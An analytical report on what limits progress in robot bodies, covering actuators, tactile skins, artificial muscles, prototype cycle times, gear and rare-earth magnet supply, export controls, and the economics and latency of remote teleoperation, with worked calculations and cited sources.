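In Fay and colleagues' analysis of the LEAP hand, finger length correlated with better performance more strongly than any other feature they varied. But lengthening this finger to 100 mm raises the torque by 25%. Heat in a motor's windings grows with the square of the torque, so it rises by 56%. A search that doesn't account for heat will select the longer finger, which may overheat the motor.

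More motors make a hand more accurate, but each one adds weight, wiring and another part that can break. In *Generating Robot Hands from Human Demonstrations*, the average fingertip error of two-fingered designs fell from 8.14 mm with three motors to 5.53 mm with four, 2.84 mm with five and 0.24 mm with six. If a hand has only one job, a linkage between its joints can replace some of the motors. Coupling the joints of a three-motor hand reduced its error when inserting a key from 2.93 mm to 1.10 mm.

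Those errors are calculated for perfect joints. If a joint 10 mm wide has 0.1 mm of play, the tip of an 80 mm finger can wobble by 0.8 mm, more than three times the six-motor hand's error. Tighter joints cost more and have more friction.

An AI could search millions of combinations of length, gearing and tendon path once someone had written down these relationships. It would find a better compromise than most engineers would, but the small motor would still be weak.

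### New skins, muscles and gears

Part of the problem is that small electric motors are weak even for their size. If a motor can lose heat only through its surface, halving all its dimensions cuts its weight by a factor of 8 and the torque it can sustain by a factor of about 11. Inference Magazine also lists high inertia and slow response among the limits of conventional actuators.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds attempts to overcome such limits through a programme based on the view that robot bodies haven't kept pace with AI. The programme's original budget was £57 million, according to Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Three Cambridge robotics projects part of £57m ARIA programme*, and ARIA's *Robot Dexterity* page now lists it as £94 million.

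Robots' tactile skins use several physical effects to sense touch. One material conducts more electricity when something presses on it. Another conducts all the time, and voltages measured across it show where the force is. A third design detects changes in a magnetic field. All of them must be soft enough to deform around an object without distorting the force they measure, but tough enough to survive the contact.

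TACTO, a fingertip skin made by the company Touchlab, may be the most advanced in use. In ARIA's *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026), Touchlab's founder, Zaki Hussein, describes a robot that used the skin to hold a piece of melting ice while an AI model detected when the ice began to slip. Hussein concludes that slip detection may not need the most elaborate sensors or very fast readings. Touchlab has fitted the skin to at least seven types of hand, and in June 2026 it kept working on the Shadow hand through repeated demonstrations at a robotics conference. The ice demonstration has no reported success rate, and Touchlab and the Shadow hand's maker both sell the hardware.

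Hussein says robots still need models that can interpret touch across different objects and tasks, as well as sensors beyond the fingertips. Rich Walker, a director of Shadow Robot, would consider it meaningful progress if a robot could reliably unscrew the lids of different bottles.

Artificial muscles replace the motor. Artimus Robotics makes soft pouches of liquid with electrodes on the outside. A voltage pulls the electrodes together and squeezes the liquid to one side, which changes the pouch's shape. The pressure is roughly

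pressure = ½ × ε × (V/d)²

where V is the voltage, d is the thickness of the insulation between the electrodes and ε measures how strongly it responds to an electric field. Insulation half as thick gives the same pressure at half the voltage, but a tiny flaw is then more likely to let a spark through.

Nick Kellaris of Artimus says in ARIA's *Smarter Robot Bodies, one year on* that the actuators' force per unit of weight has risen tenfold since the project began. The article gives no starting value, so readers can't tell how the actuators compare with motors. Artimus has built a first gripper with the actuators and is trying to speed up some slow manufacturing steps.

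Other muscles avoid high voltages. The University of Coimbra's *UC researchers develop artificial muscles that adapt to their surroundings* describes one, developed outside ARIA's programme, that boils water with a flexible heater. It runs on 24 volts, pushes with more than 50 newtons and deforms at just over 16% a second. A 20% change in length therefore takes more than a second, which is slow for a finger catching a cup.

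Three ARIA projects aim to eliminate most gearboxes. One transmits rotation through magnets instead of gear teeth, and another shrinks a magnetic actuator that moves in a straight line. The third uses clutches to share one gearbox among several joints, which would save weight but might limit how many joints can move independently at once.

ARIA also funds work to speed up design. The company Vsim built a simulator for the other teams, and says that training a robot for a task now takes minutes instead of hours. This shortens the training needed to evaluate each new hand the teams consider.

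The extra money is mainly for turning components into complete machines that work outside a laboratory. Hussein's experience suggests this money is needed because fitting a promising sensor to a working hand took mechanical design, electronics, calibration, software and testing.

### What a search can't look up

Better design search helps most where engineers already know how the materials behave.

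| Part | What a search can choose | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Finger | Lengths, joint angles, gearing, number of motors | Play, friction and wear in the joints |
| Tactile skin | Sensor spacing, wiring layout | Drift in the readings, damage from rubbing |
| Liquid-filled muscle | Pouch shape, insulation thickness | The voltage at which the insulation fails, loss of force with age |
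| Magnetic gearing | Position and strength of the magnets | Heating and energy losses in the finished unit |

Magnetic gearing looks like the easiest of these for an AI. The fields of known magnets follow well-tested equations, so a program can compare thousands of arrangements before anyone makes one. A new skin looks like the hardest because its most important properties may not be in any database. Inference Magazine expects AI to be very useful for finding and modelling materials, but notes that the models depend on experimental data.

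Some of those experiments are quick. In RoboBuilder, an afternoon of simple bench tests could correct a fivefold error about a plastic pin, and the AI identified which tests were needed. Endurance tests take longer. A finger that closes 1,000 times an hour for ten hours a day closes 3.65 million times a year. At one closure a second, testing a year's use takes six weeks, and a faster test may overheat the joint and wear it out in a way that normal use would not.

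## Prototyping cycles and component lead times

Before that six-week test of opening and closing a finger can begin, engineers have to design the finger, order its parts, assemble it and get it working. If it breaks, they start again. Inference Magazine argues that better robot bodies have to wait for prototypes and manufacturing, but it gives no durations. Adding some shows how much AI would have to change the process.

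### One revision of a forearm

Figure's second humanoid, Figure 02, put sheet-metal parts into fixtures at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. After a first trial that BMW Group says lasted several weeks, the robot worked there daily for six months. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* names the forearm as the part that failed most often. A forearm has to fit a wrist with three directions of movement into a narrow space that gets hot. In Figure 02, it also held a circuit board that passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors. Figure removed that board when it redesigned the electronics for its next robot.

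A change like this goes through seven steps:

1. **Design.** Engineers redraw the housing, lay out the electronics and check that everything fits.
2. **Ordering.** They send drawings to machine shops and order motors, gears and bearings.
3. **Machining or moulding.** A computer-controlled (CNC) machine cuts the prototype parts from solid metal. Some parts of Figure's earlier robot spent over a week on one, according to Figure's *BotQ*.
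4. **Circuit boards.** One supplier etches the boards and another may solder on the chips. A small batch might take one to three weeks, and a wrong connection means ordering another.
5. **Assembly.** Technicians fit the parts and route the cables.
6. **Debugging.** Someone has to find out why the wrist shakes, or why a sensor drops out when the elbow bends.
7. **Endurance testing.** The forearm repeats its work until it fails or reaches a target number of hours.

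When a team orders parts on the same day, assembly can't finish until the last one arrives, so the wait equals the longest lead time, not the sum of them. A faster 3D printer would not have shortened the two-week wait for a motor that Selvaraj and Kuosmanen mention in SoTA Letters.

A whole new robot takes longer to develop than a new forearm. In *Figure Unveils Next-Gen Conversational Humanoid Robot*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Martin writes that Figure 02 came ten months after the company's first humanoid and credits Nvidia's own simulator with speeding up the work. Figure 03 followed 14 months later, in October 2025 (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). Tesla took about as long to get from its first Optimus prototype, in September 2022, to the second generation, in December 2023. 1X was quicker. It showed NEO Beta in August 2024, NEO Gamma six months later, and the household version eight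 months after that.

These gaps are only a rough guide, because companies time launches for publicity and start on the next robot before finishing the last. Figure's dates do give some idea of how much of the time goes to design. Robotic Magazine's *Figure AI shows latest robot* dates the BotQ announcement, in which Figure said the design of Figure 03 was complete, to March 2025. The launch came seven months later, so half of the 14-month gap came after the design was complete.

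### What instant design would save

If AI accelerates a share f of a cycle by a factor k and leaves the rest alone, the whole cycle speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Consider a revision that takes 26 weeks. The durations below are assumed, except that the endurance test is the six-week finger test.

| Step | Symbol | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Design | D | 8 |
| Waiting for the slowest part | L | 7 |
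| Assembly | A | 2 |
| Debugging | B | 3 |
| Endurance test | E | 6 |

Design takes 8 of the cycle's 26 weeks, or 31%. If AI made design instant, 18 weeks would remain and S would be 26/18, or 1.44. Making design ten times faster would give an S of 1.38, so any further speedup in design would add very little.

However large k becomes, S can't exceed 1/(1 − f). A tenfold speed-up would require AI to accelerate at least 90% of the cycle, which leaves at most 2.6 weeks for everything it can't speed up. If AI had eliminated all seven months before March 2025, which must have included some prototyping as well as design, Figure would have moved only twice as fast.

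This arithmetic is the sceptics' strongest argument, and it is correct if the other 18 weeks stay the same. Some of that time can probably be cut, because a lot of debugging is computer work of the kind that Claude did 38 times faster than unaided staff in Project Fetch. If design and debugging were both instant, the cycle would take 15 weeks, a 1.73-fold speed-up. The wait for parts and the endurance test are harder to shorten.

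### Gears, screws and the machines that cut them

Actuators make up 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. They also contain most of the components that are hard to buy.

A harmonic reducer is a compact gearbox with almost no play. An oval part called the wave generator presses a thin, flexible toothed cup against a rigid ring that has slightly more teeth. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, each turn of the motor moves the cup by two teeth, which gives a ratio of 200/2, or 100 to 1. The bearing around the wave generator bends out of round twice in every turn, so it must be precise and unusually resistant to fatigue.

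A planetary roller screw converts a motor's rotation into a straight push. It works like a bolt moving through a nut, with threaded rollers in between to carry the load. Humanoid.guide (2026), an industry guide, calls these screws the largest single parts cost, at roughly 20%. It cites lead times of 14 months and expects thread grinding to limit supply through 2027–2028. If a new forearm had to wait 14 months for its screw, the example cycle would stretch to 80 weeks, and reducing design time to zero would speed it up by a factor of only 1.11.

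A prototype shouldn't have to wait that long, though. Humanoid.guide reports that one precision grinding machine makes six to eight wave generators a day. Grinding the wave generators for a robot with 20 harmonic reducers (an assumed number) would therefore take one machine about three days. The rest of any long wait is time in a queue, which a customer can jump.

There may not be much of a queue for harmonic reducers yet. Calypso Research's *Humanoid Robotics* estimates that near-term humanoid production would use about 40% of the world's present capacity even in its most optimistic case, though its central forecast for 2028 would require more than all of that capacity. Reducers are therefore more likely to limit the size of a fleet than the pace of research, unless the research needs thousands of robots.

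More capacity requires more grinding machines, and few firms build precise ones. The newsletter The Body Problem found that the United States imports its grinding machines mainly from Germany, Taiwan and Japan, measured by value, so a dispute with China wouldn't cut off American suppliers. But the trade data covers 222,000 machines at an average price of $608. Most must be small workshop grinders that couldn't make a roller screw, so the totals are little help in estimating how quickly anyone could buy a suitable machine.

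Hands pose a different problem because they need custom parts that nobody keeps in stock, so the first lead time includes the time to develop them. Figure says in its Figure 03 announcement that it developed its own touch sensors because it found none on the market that would survive real use. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that a Tesla engineer named the hand as one of the hardest parts of Optimus to design, along with custom gears that aren't yet reliable enough.

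### Magnets and export licences

The strongest small motors use magnets made with the rare earth neodymium. Small additions of heavier rare earths, such as dysprosium, help the magnets stay magnetised when the motor gets hot. China makes almost 95% of the world's permanent magnets, up from about half two decades ago, according to the International Energy Agency's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*.

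On 4 April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven heavy rare earths and for magnets containing them. Magnet exports fell by 51% that month, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in Batteries International's *EV production facing dead end as China tightens rare earths grip* (2025). In May they roughly halved again, to a five-year low of 1,238 tonnes, according to Trivium China's *Export controls drive China's REE magnet exports to five-year low* (2025). By late June the government had approved only about a quarter of the applications from car suppliers. According to Wood Mackenzie, the effects on BMW, Suzuki, Ford and others ranged from minor supplier delays to month-long production halts for particular models.

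Less than three weeks after the controls began, Elon Musk said the "magnet issue" had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Plan Hampered by China Rare Earth Curbs* (2025). China granted some permits on 14 May, as S&P Global noted, 40 days after the rule took effect. If a licence adds six weeks to the wait for the slowest part in the example, the cycle grows to 32 weeks, and instant design speeds it up by a factor of 1.33 instead of 1.44. An AI could fill in the licence application faster, but officials would still decide whether to approve it.

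The shortage didn't last everywhere. China's magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, although China limited shipments to the United States and, since January, to Japan (Hsiao, *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, 2026). Exports to the United States were 512 tonnes in August, 13% lower than a year earlier (MiningMX, *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit*, 2026). China also announced much wider controls in October 2025 but suspended them the next month, and the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

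Robots need very little of this material. The United States received only 512 tonnes that August, but that would be enough for about 170,000 humanoids at an assumed 3 kg each. A laboratory that needs magnets for ten prototypes depends much more on getting a licence, and on finding someone to make the right shape, than on total supply.

China has since extended licensing to robots themselves. From 29 December 2026, exporters will need permission to sell some advanced legged robots abroad (Stan, 2026, *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*). The hardware rule exempts most two-legged robots, and it covers joints only if they are made for controlled robots and exceed both 200 newton-metres of torque and 100 newton-metres per kilogram. The rules on software and know-how are broader, applying to every type of legged robot and including dexterous hands, simulation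 tools and systems for training AI models. It isn't clear how customs officers will treat the operating system inside an exempt humanoid.

### Hours that only a robot can accumulate

Figure 02 ran for more than 1,250 hours during its six months at BMW, or about seven hours a day. A robot running 20 hours a day would reach 1,250 hours in about nine weeks. A company in a hurry could therefore have learned about the forearm sooner by running the robot for more hours each day, but it would still have needed weeks.

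Testing many copies of a part at once helps with failures that happen at random, at a rate that doesn't change with age, because only the total hours of testing matter. After H hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the average time between failures is more than about H/3. If a hundred hands each run for ten hours without trouble, H is 1,000, so the average is probably above 333 hours. One hand would have to run for about six weeks to provide the same evidence.

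Testing more units at once does not reveal wear any sooner. If a tendon frays after 500 hours of use, none of the hundred hands will show it after ten. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that will practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. Ten thousand robots working ten hours a day would log 100,000 hours daily and quickly expose loose connectors and faulty chips, but after a week no robot would have more than 70 hours of wear. Musk listed making sure that the robot doesn't wear out after a month among the problems Tesla still has to solve, and observing a robot's condition beyond its first month takes more than a month, however many robots Tesla runs.

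Careful measurement can shorten the test when wear is gradual. If a gear loses 0.01 mm in its first 100 hours and can lose 0.1 mm before it fails, it should last about 1,000 hours. An AI with good sensor data might make many such predictions from a week of running. It would do worse with cracks, which can grow unnoticed for a long time before the part suddenly breaks.

### Ways to shorten the cycle

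Proponents of rapid progress don't have to accept the 26 weeks. If a project needs r revisions, it takes

r × (D + L + A + B + E)

and AI, money or political will could change most of these terms. The table starts with four revisions and adds one improvement at a time, each on top of the ones before. All the numbers are assumptions.

| Improvement added | Change | Weeks | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
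| None | | 104 | 1x |
| Instant design | D from 8 to 0 | 72 | 1.4x |
| Half as many revisions | r from 4 to 2 | 36 | 2.9x |
| Slowest part arrives within a week | L from 7 to 1 | 24 | 4.3x |
| Faster debugging | B from 3 to 1 | 20 | 5.2x |
| Endurance test on the final revision only | E counted once | 14 | 7.4x |

A sevenfold speedup is much larger than a 1.44-fold one. Every step in it is physically possible, but it would require several improvements to succeed together, and the evidence is stronger for some of them than for others.

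**Fewer prototypes** would lower r, which multiplies everything else and is where better reasoning ought to help most. RoboBuilder is encouraging because some bench tests and a corrected simulator took its agents from no working robots to mostly working ones on the easiest tasks. But a toy-brick robot that doesn't work fails visibly within minutes, whereas Figure's forearm problem emerged over months of factory work. Parts of Tesla's Optimus are also still changing four years after the first prototype. It seems reasonable to expect AI to save some rounds, but it is hard to find a precedent for a new hand that needed only one.

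A team that skips the endurance test on early revisions is betting that the final version will pass. If that version fails in the fifth week of the test, the team has to go back to design with most of the schedule used up.

**Building many variants at once** also lowers r. If each design has a 20% chance of working, a team that tries them one by one needs five rounds on average. With eight different designs in the first round, the chance that at least one works is

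1 − 0.8⁸ = 83%

so 1.2 rounds would do on average. That assumes the designs fail independently, but eight hands with the same weak tendon would all fail together. The team also loses the chance to use what it learned from the first design in the second, and ENPIRE's eight robots sped up its software search by only about 2.5 times for a similar reason. Small parts suit this approach best. Fay and colleagues built four hands to test their search, whereas eight variants of a whole humanoid would need eight sets of actuators.

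**Stock parts** lower L, and often D too. A laboratory can also buy the whole robot. Unitree delivers in four to eight weeks and makers such as Fourier in 12 to 24, according to Robotics Center of Silicon Valley's *Humanoid Robot Supply Chain in 2026* (2026), a guide for buyers. Most research on control policies already uses purchased robots. Buying them may become harder in the US, where the communications regulator announced plans in July to restrict imports of new foreign-made humanoids and four-legged robots, according to TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots Part 2* (2026).

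The drawback of using only stock parts is that they limit a robot's performance. For example, motors without rare earths exist, and Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026* notes that appliance makers such as Gree, LG and Midea hold most of the patents on them. But according to Fortune, Musk says Optimus needs rare-earth magnets in its arms so that motors in a small space don't overheat or break. Cheap ferrite magnets have roughly a third of the field strength of neodymium ones. A motor's torque is proportional to the field times the current, so the same motor would need about three times the current to produce the same torque, and its windings would produce about nine times the heat. Washing machines can use a bigger motor to avoid this, but a robot's forearm has no room for one.

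**Printing and in-house machining** lower L only if a printer or CNC machine can make the slowest part. These machines can often make housings, brackets and fingertips, but almost never magnets, chips or precision gears. Figure went further and brought production of its actuators, batteries and sensors in-house. It still needed outside suppliers for individual components, and describes building that supply chain as a year-long effort.

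Figure also switched from machining to moulds and dies, and parts that had spent over a week on a CNC machine now take under 20 seconds. Humanoid.guide calculates that this is more than 30,000 times faster, but the comparison covers only the time per part once the mould exists. If a mould takes eight weeks to make (an assumption) and machining takes one week per part, a shop with one machine saves time with the mould only after the eighth copy. Because a change of shape may then require a new mould, moulds hinder a company that is still revising its robot, though they speed up production once the design is finished.

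**Paying for priority** shortens the queueing part of L. A prototype's gears need only a few days on a grinding machine, so a rich customer could plausibly turn months into weeks, and AI companies that spend billions on computing could easily outbid a maker of factory equipment. They could also stock spares of every motor and gear, which would have prevented Selvaraj and Kuosmanen's two-week wait. Money has less effect on an export licence. The IEA reports that some large carmakers had to cut output or temporarily close factories in 2025 because they could not get magnets, despite having strong reasons to pay for them.

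**Wartime conversion of factories** would add capacity and shorten L for everyone, but only after a delay. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run plant in the spring of 1941 to build a bomber that another company had already designed and flown. It completed the first one there in the autumn of 1942 and was building about one an hour in 1944.

Tesla is attempting something similar in peacetime, on the Fremont site where it used to build the Model S and Model X. Lambert reports that Tesla has installed most of a line meant for a million robots a year. Musk expects to need at least another year to reach the full rate of about 20,000 a week, because parts of the design are still changing. Output has grown roughly tenfold in recent months, according to The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, but the company has had trouble with the hands, the automated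 equipment and suppliers. Figure increased production more smoothly with the robot it had redesigned to be made with moulds, going from one a day to one an hour in under 120 days, though at a far smaller scale than Tesla's.

A government could order more factories for gears and magnets before anyone knew which robot would use the parts, since almost any humanoid will need both. Ordering a million robot hands would be much riskier if the design hadn't yet lasted a month.

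## Robots piloted remotely by people

Companies can put robots to work before the robots have a reliable control policy, because a person in another building or country can operate the robot and supply the judgement its policy lacks.

How much labour remote piloting saves depends on what the operator does. If one operator moves one robot's arms for the whole job, the job takes at least as many hours of human work as before, and usually several times more. If the operator only steps in when the robot drops something or gets stuck, they control its arms for a minute or two each time, and the robot does the rest alone. A person supervising many robots may never touch the controls. For example, they might approve a driverless car's request to cross a line to pass a parked lorry, and the car then does the driving itself.

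The connection matters most under full control, because the operator has to see the result of each movement almost immediately.

### From the operator's hand to the robot's and back

Suppose an operator wearing a headset reaches for a cup through a distant robot.

1. The headset and hand controllers measure the position of the operator's head and hands.
2. Software smooths out any tremor and converts the hand's position into a target for the gripper.
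3. The network carries the target to the robot.
4. The robot works out its joint angles, and its motors move the arm.
5. A camera films the result. The robot compresses the video, the network carries it back, and the operator's computer decompresses it.
6. The operator sees where the gripper went and reacts, which takes a person about 200 milliseconds (ms).

Distance is often a small part of the delay. Light in an optical fibre takes about 30 ms to make the 6,000 km round trip between Manila and Tokyo. In *Maximum acceptable communication delay for the realization of telesurgery*, Nankaku, Tokunaga and colleagues (2022) allow 20 ms for a typical round trip within Japan and 50 ms for compressing and decompressing the video. Smoothing the hand-position data can add far more delay. A computer can average the last 400 ms of positions almost instantly, but the result lags the hand by about 200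 ms. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), the robot maker AgiBot's Maniformer team warns that filters that run in under a millisecond can add over 200 ms of lag in this way.

If the operator's hand moves at 20 cm a second and the video is 250 ms late, the gripper on the screen is 5 cm behind the real one. The operator overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. A simple model treats the operator as someone who reduces the error x at a rate proportional to the error they can see:

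dx/dt = −k × x(t − τ)

If τ is the total delay, including the operator's reaction time, and k is how aggressively the operator corrects, the hand settles without overshooting only if k × τ is below about 0.37. When τ doubles, the operator therefore has to correct half as aggressively. Adding 100 ms to a 200 ms reaction time makes each fine adjustment take 50% longer.

Whole tasks slow down less than that, because only part of a task is fine adjustment. Nankaku and colleagues had 34 people, from medical students to surgeons experienced in robotic surgery, do four tasks with a surgical robot on a platform that swayed 12 times a minute.

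| Delay | Touch nine holes in order | Pass a rope between hands | Move five sticks | Transfer six rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 s | 39.6 s | 27.2 s | 40.7 s |
| 70 ms | 23.3 s | 44.9 s | 32.1 s | 47.0 s |
| 100 ms | 23.9 s | 47.5 s | 34.1 s | 51.2 s |
| 150 ms | 27.9 s | 53.8 s | 42.3 s | 58.7 s |

With a 100 ms delay, the tasks took 20 to 27% longer than with no delay, and at 150 ms they took 36 to 56% longer. Mistakes rose steeply between 200 and 300 ms. Everyone tried the delays in order from shortest to longest, so practice probably made the measured effect smaller. Nankaku and colleagues put the acceptable limit for surgery at 100 ms, and AgiBot's team recommends about the same limit for collecting robot data.

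People cope with much longer delays when the scene is still and they can wait to see the result of each step. In *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (2024), operators did as well as usual with a round-trip delay of one second. At two seconds, their success rate at fitting a sample into a slot fell from 90% to 65%, partly because they felt the contact forces too late. Shorter delays can cause problems with soft tissue. In a suturing test described in *Enhancing telesurgical safety with predictive digital twin synchronization*, operators tore 2 of 15 stitches at 600 ms and 7 of 15 at 900 ms. With a virtual model that predicted the robot's movement, they tore none at 600 ms and 3 at 900 ms.

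A better interface can save more time than a faster network. AgiBot's team timed operators picking an item off the floor and putting it on a table behind the robot. They took 35.7 seconds when they controlled every part of the robot with hand controllers, and 16.7 seconds when software moved the waist and the headset steered the base and head. Six operators also improved between two- and four-and-a-half-fold with five to seven weeks of practice, so some of the slowness that Zhou and colleagues measured should disappear in a permanent workforce. Comfort is a harder limit. Operators lasted about 19 minutes in virtual reality before it became unpleasant, compared with 62 minutes at a screen.

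### A home robot with a person inside the headset

NEO, 1X's $20,000 humanoid, is the best-known attempt to sell full remote control to households. For a chore that NEO can't do on its own, the owner books a "1X Expert" to guide it, according to 1X's *NEO Home Robot* page. Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, said teleoperators would do much of the work at first, according to DroneXL (2025).

Around its launch in October 2025, 1X's NEO robot took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. At that pace, loading 30 items would take 50 minutes and cost about $4 in operator wages at $5 an hour, or $17 at $20 an hour. Few households would pay $17 to have a dishwasher loaded. 1X improved the robot in July 2026 by giving it new hands with 25 joints and touch sensors, though some movements in the demonstration were pre-programmed or remotely controlled, according to a Wired interview cited in 钟 (2026),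 *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*.

Contrary Research's *1X* profile says the company has started its first consumer deployments. It is unclear how much of the work remote operators do in these deployments. OODA Loop's *1X Neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* noted that, before the planned deliveries, 1X had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous.

### Shelf-stockers in Tokyo, operators in Manila

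Telexistence, a Tokyo start-up, has the clearest working example of people taking over only when a robot needs help. Since 2022 it has installed robots that restock drinks in more than 300 convenience stores. About 60 employees of a partner company, Astro Robotics, monitor them around the clock from Manila. When a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a headset and uses joysticks to recover the can, according to a Rest of World article quoted in Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*.

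The robots need help about 4% of the time, and each operator handles up to 50 of them for $250 to $315 a month, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*. That is under $2 an hour for a 40-hour week. Telexistence advertised for pilots in Japan in 2022 at a starting wage of 1,450 yen an hour, about $11 at the time (SoraNews24, *Convenience store robot pilots wanted*, 2022).

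The ratio of 50 robots to one person is probably a peak. A robot can restock up to 1,000 drinks a day, according to The Robot Report. If each robot fails on 4% of them, 50 robots would produce 2,000 failures a day, or one every 43 seconds around the clock, and one person could hardly keep up. If all 60 employees shared the failures of 300 robots, each would handle 200 a day, or one every two and a half minutes of an eight-hour shift, which is much more plausible.

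Even with only five robots per employee, wages come to at most $63 per robot per month, assuming each store has one robot. The Star's *Robot arms are replacing shelf stockers in Japan's stores* (2022) reported that FamilyMart pays a monthly fee covering the robot, its maintenance and the remote staff. Telexistence can therefore earn money without eliminating the last 4%, and with wages this low it has no strong reason to try.

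### Driverless cars and delivery robots

Driverless taxis have used remote staff for longer and on a larger scale. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control*. The agents respond to requests from the car's software, which can reject their advice. About half of them work in the Philippines. Only a US-based response team could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

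Video and messages take a median of 150 ms to travel one way between Waymo's cars and its American centres, and 250 ms for its centres abroad. These delays would be too long for precise control but are acceptable for most advice. Tesla's remote staff can also drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. At that speed a car covers 1.3 metres in 300 ms, a delay that some researchers consider dangerous for remote driving. Tesla did not disclose its delay to Senator Edward J. Markey's office, which published the companies' answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* in 2026.

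All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often staff intervene, but Waymo's other figures limit how much help its cars could be getting. Each week, seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work and Waymo's cars give over 400,000 rides, so human help can't average more than about 1.8 minutes per ride. The true average must be lower because agents spend some of their time waiting for questions.

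Sidewalk delivery robots show that a robot can work and still spread slowly. In the Cotra and Lee debate, Lee recalled that when he saw Starship's robots six years earlier, they seemed ready to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still far from ubiquitous. Lee suspects that a mix of engineering work, maintenance labour, and thin profit margins has slowed their spread.

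### How many robots one person can cover

If a robot needs help 5% of the time, one operator can in theory cover 20. But two or three will sometimes need help at the same time, and all but one will have to wait.

Suppose a robot works for 19 minutes on average before it needs help, and the help takes one minute on average, with both times varying at random. (Technically, both follow exponential distributions.) If one operator looks after N robots and is idle for a share P₀ of the time, the operator completes 1 − P₀ jobs a minute. Each robot therefore gets help once every N / (1 − P₀) minutes. That interval consists of 19 minutes of work, one minute of help and the wait, so

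average wait = N / (1 − P₀) − 20 minutes

The idle share comes from standard queueing theory:

1 / P₀ = Σ from k = 0 to N of [ N! / (N − k)! × (1/19)ᵏ ]

| Robots per operator | Operator's time spent helping | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 3 seconds |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 14 seconds |
| 10 | 48% | 44% | 41 seconds |
| 20 | 87% | 84% | 3 minutes |

When one operator covers 20 robots, the average wait for help is three times as long as the help itself, and each robot works 82% of the time instead of 95%. A three-minute wait may be acceptable for a robot stocking shelves, but not for a car blocking a junction or a kitchen robot holding a hot pan. An operator who had to answer 80% of requests immediately could cover only about five robots.

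Sharing operators greatly reduces waiting. If ten operators jointly cover 100 robots, the ratio is still ten robots to one operator, but fewer than 4% of requests have to wait and the average wait is under a second. Even with 150 robots, the average wait would be no more than about seven seconds. A large company can therefore run far more robots per operator than a small one whose robots are of the same kind and fail at the same rate.

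Sharing operators among robots works when the robots fail independently. A power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights, or a new can shape, would make many robots need help at once, and a team sized for ordinary days would fall behind. The calculation also holds only if an operator can fix the problem remotely. A robot that has fallen behind a shelf or run out of charge needs someone on site.

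### Piloting as a bridge to autonomy

Piloted robots can earn revenue years before autonomous ones could, and they get cheaper to operate as their control policies improve. If better policies cut the need for help from 5% to 2.5%, each operator can cover about twice as many robots. Developers can also use the requests for help to find where the policy fails and as training data. Telexistence is giving its data to a San Francisco start-up that builds fully autonomous robots, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* (2025).

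Most of this advantage depends on the robot already doing nearly all the work itself. When a person fully controls the robot, piloting moves labour to places with lower wages without reducing it. One author in The Robot Report thinks 1X should sell NEO as a way for people to do housework remotely. That could be valuable where workers are scarce and immigration is limited, as in Japan.

Alex Zhou, the founder of LinkerBot, estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide last year but that only a few thousand do actual work, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment. Cheap remote labour hasn't put those machines to work, probably because full remote control is still too slow or too limited for most jobs. The number of robots therefore isn't the immediate obstacle, though piloting at the scale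 of a national workforce would need millions more.

Remote help also makes it hard to tell how autonomous a robot is. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) reports a check of ten promotional videos from six robot makers in October. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was autonomous, five included no statement about autonomy, one was partly labelled, and one could not be checked because it had no captions. Official statistics can also mislead. Waymo reported 21 "disengagements" of its driving system over more than 600,000 miles in 2020, while a former remote operator reportedly described intervening about 30 times a day, as Markey's office noted. The two numbers may count different things. Operator-hours per robot-hour would be more useful because it measures how much human labour a robot needs, regardless of how the company defines an intervention.

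A home robot's cameras make privacy a particular problem. Early NEO buyers must agree to let 1X employees see into their homes and control the robot, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*. Owners can choose when operators connect, mark rooms as off limits and have the software blur people's faces. These controls help, but operators may still see private things such as letters left on a table, and they can use the robot's hands to open drawers.

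It is also unclear who is to blame when a robot follows bad advice. The companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous instructions, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Markey has asked the road-safety regulator to investigate and is drafting a bill.

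### When the pilot is an AI model

A company that uses people to pilot its robots remotely already has most of what an AI pilot would need: cameras, a data connection, a way to send commands and a way for the robot to request help. It could send each request to a general-purpose model first, and to a person only if the model fails. If the model handled 80% of requests, a robot that needs help 5% of the time would need a person 1% of the time, and one person could cover 100 robots on average instead of 20. The gain might be smaller in practice, because the remaining requests would be the hardest and probably the slowest to resolve.

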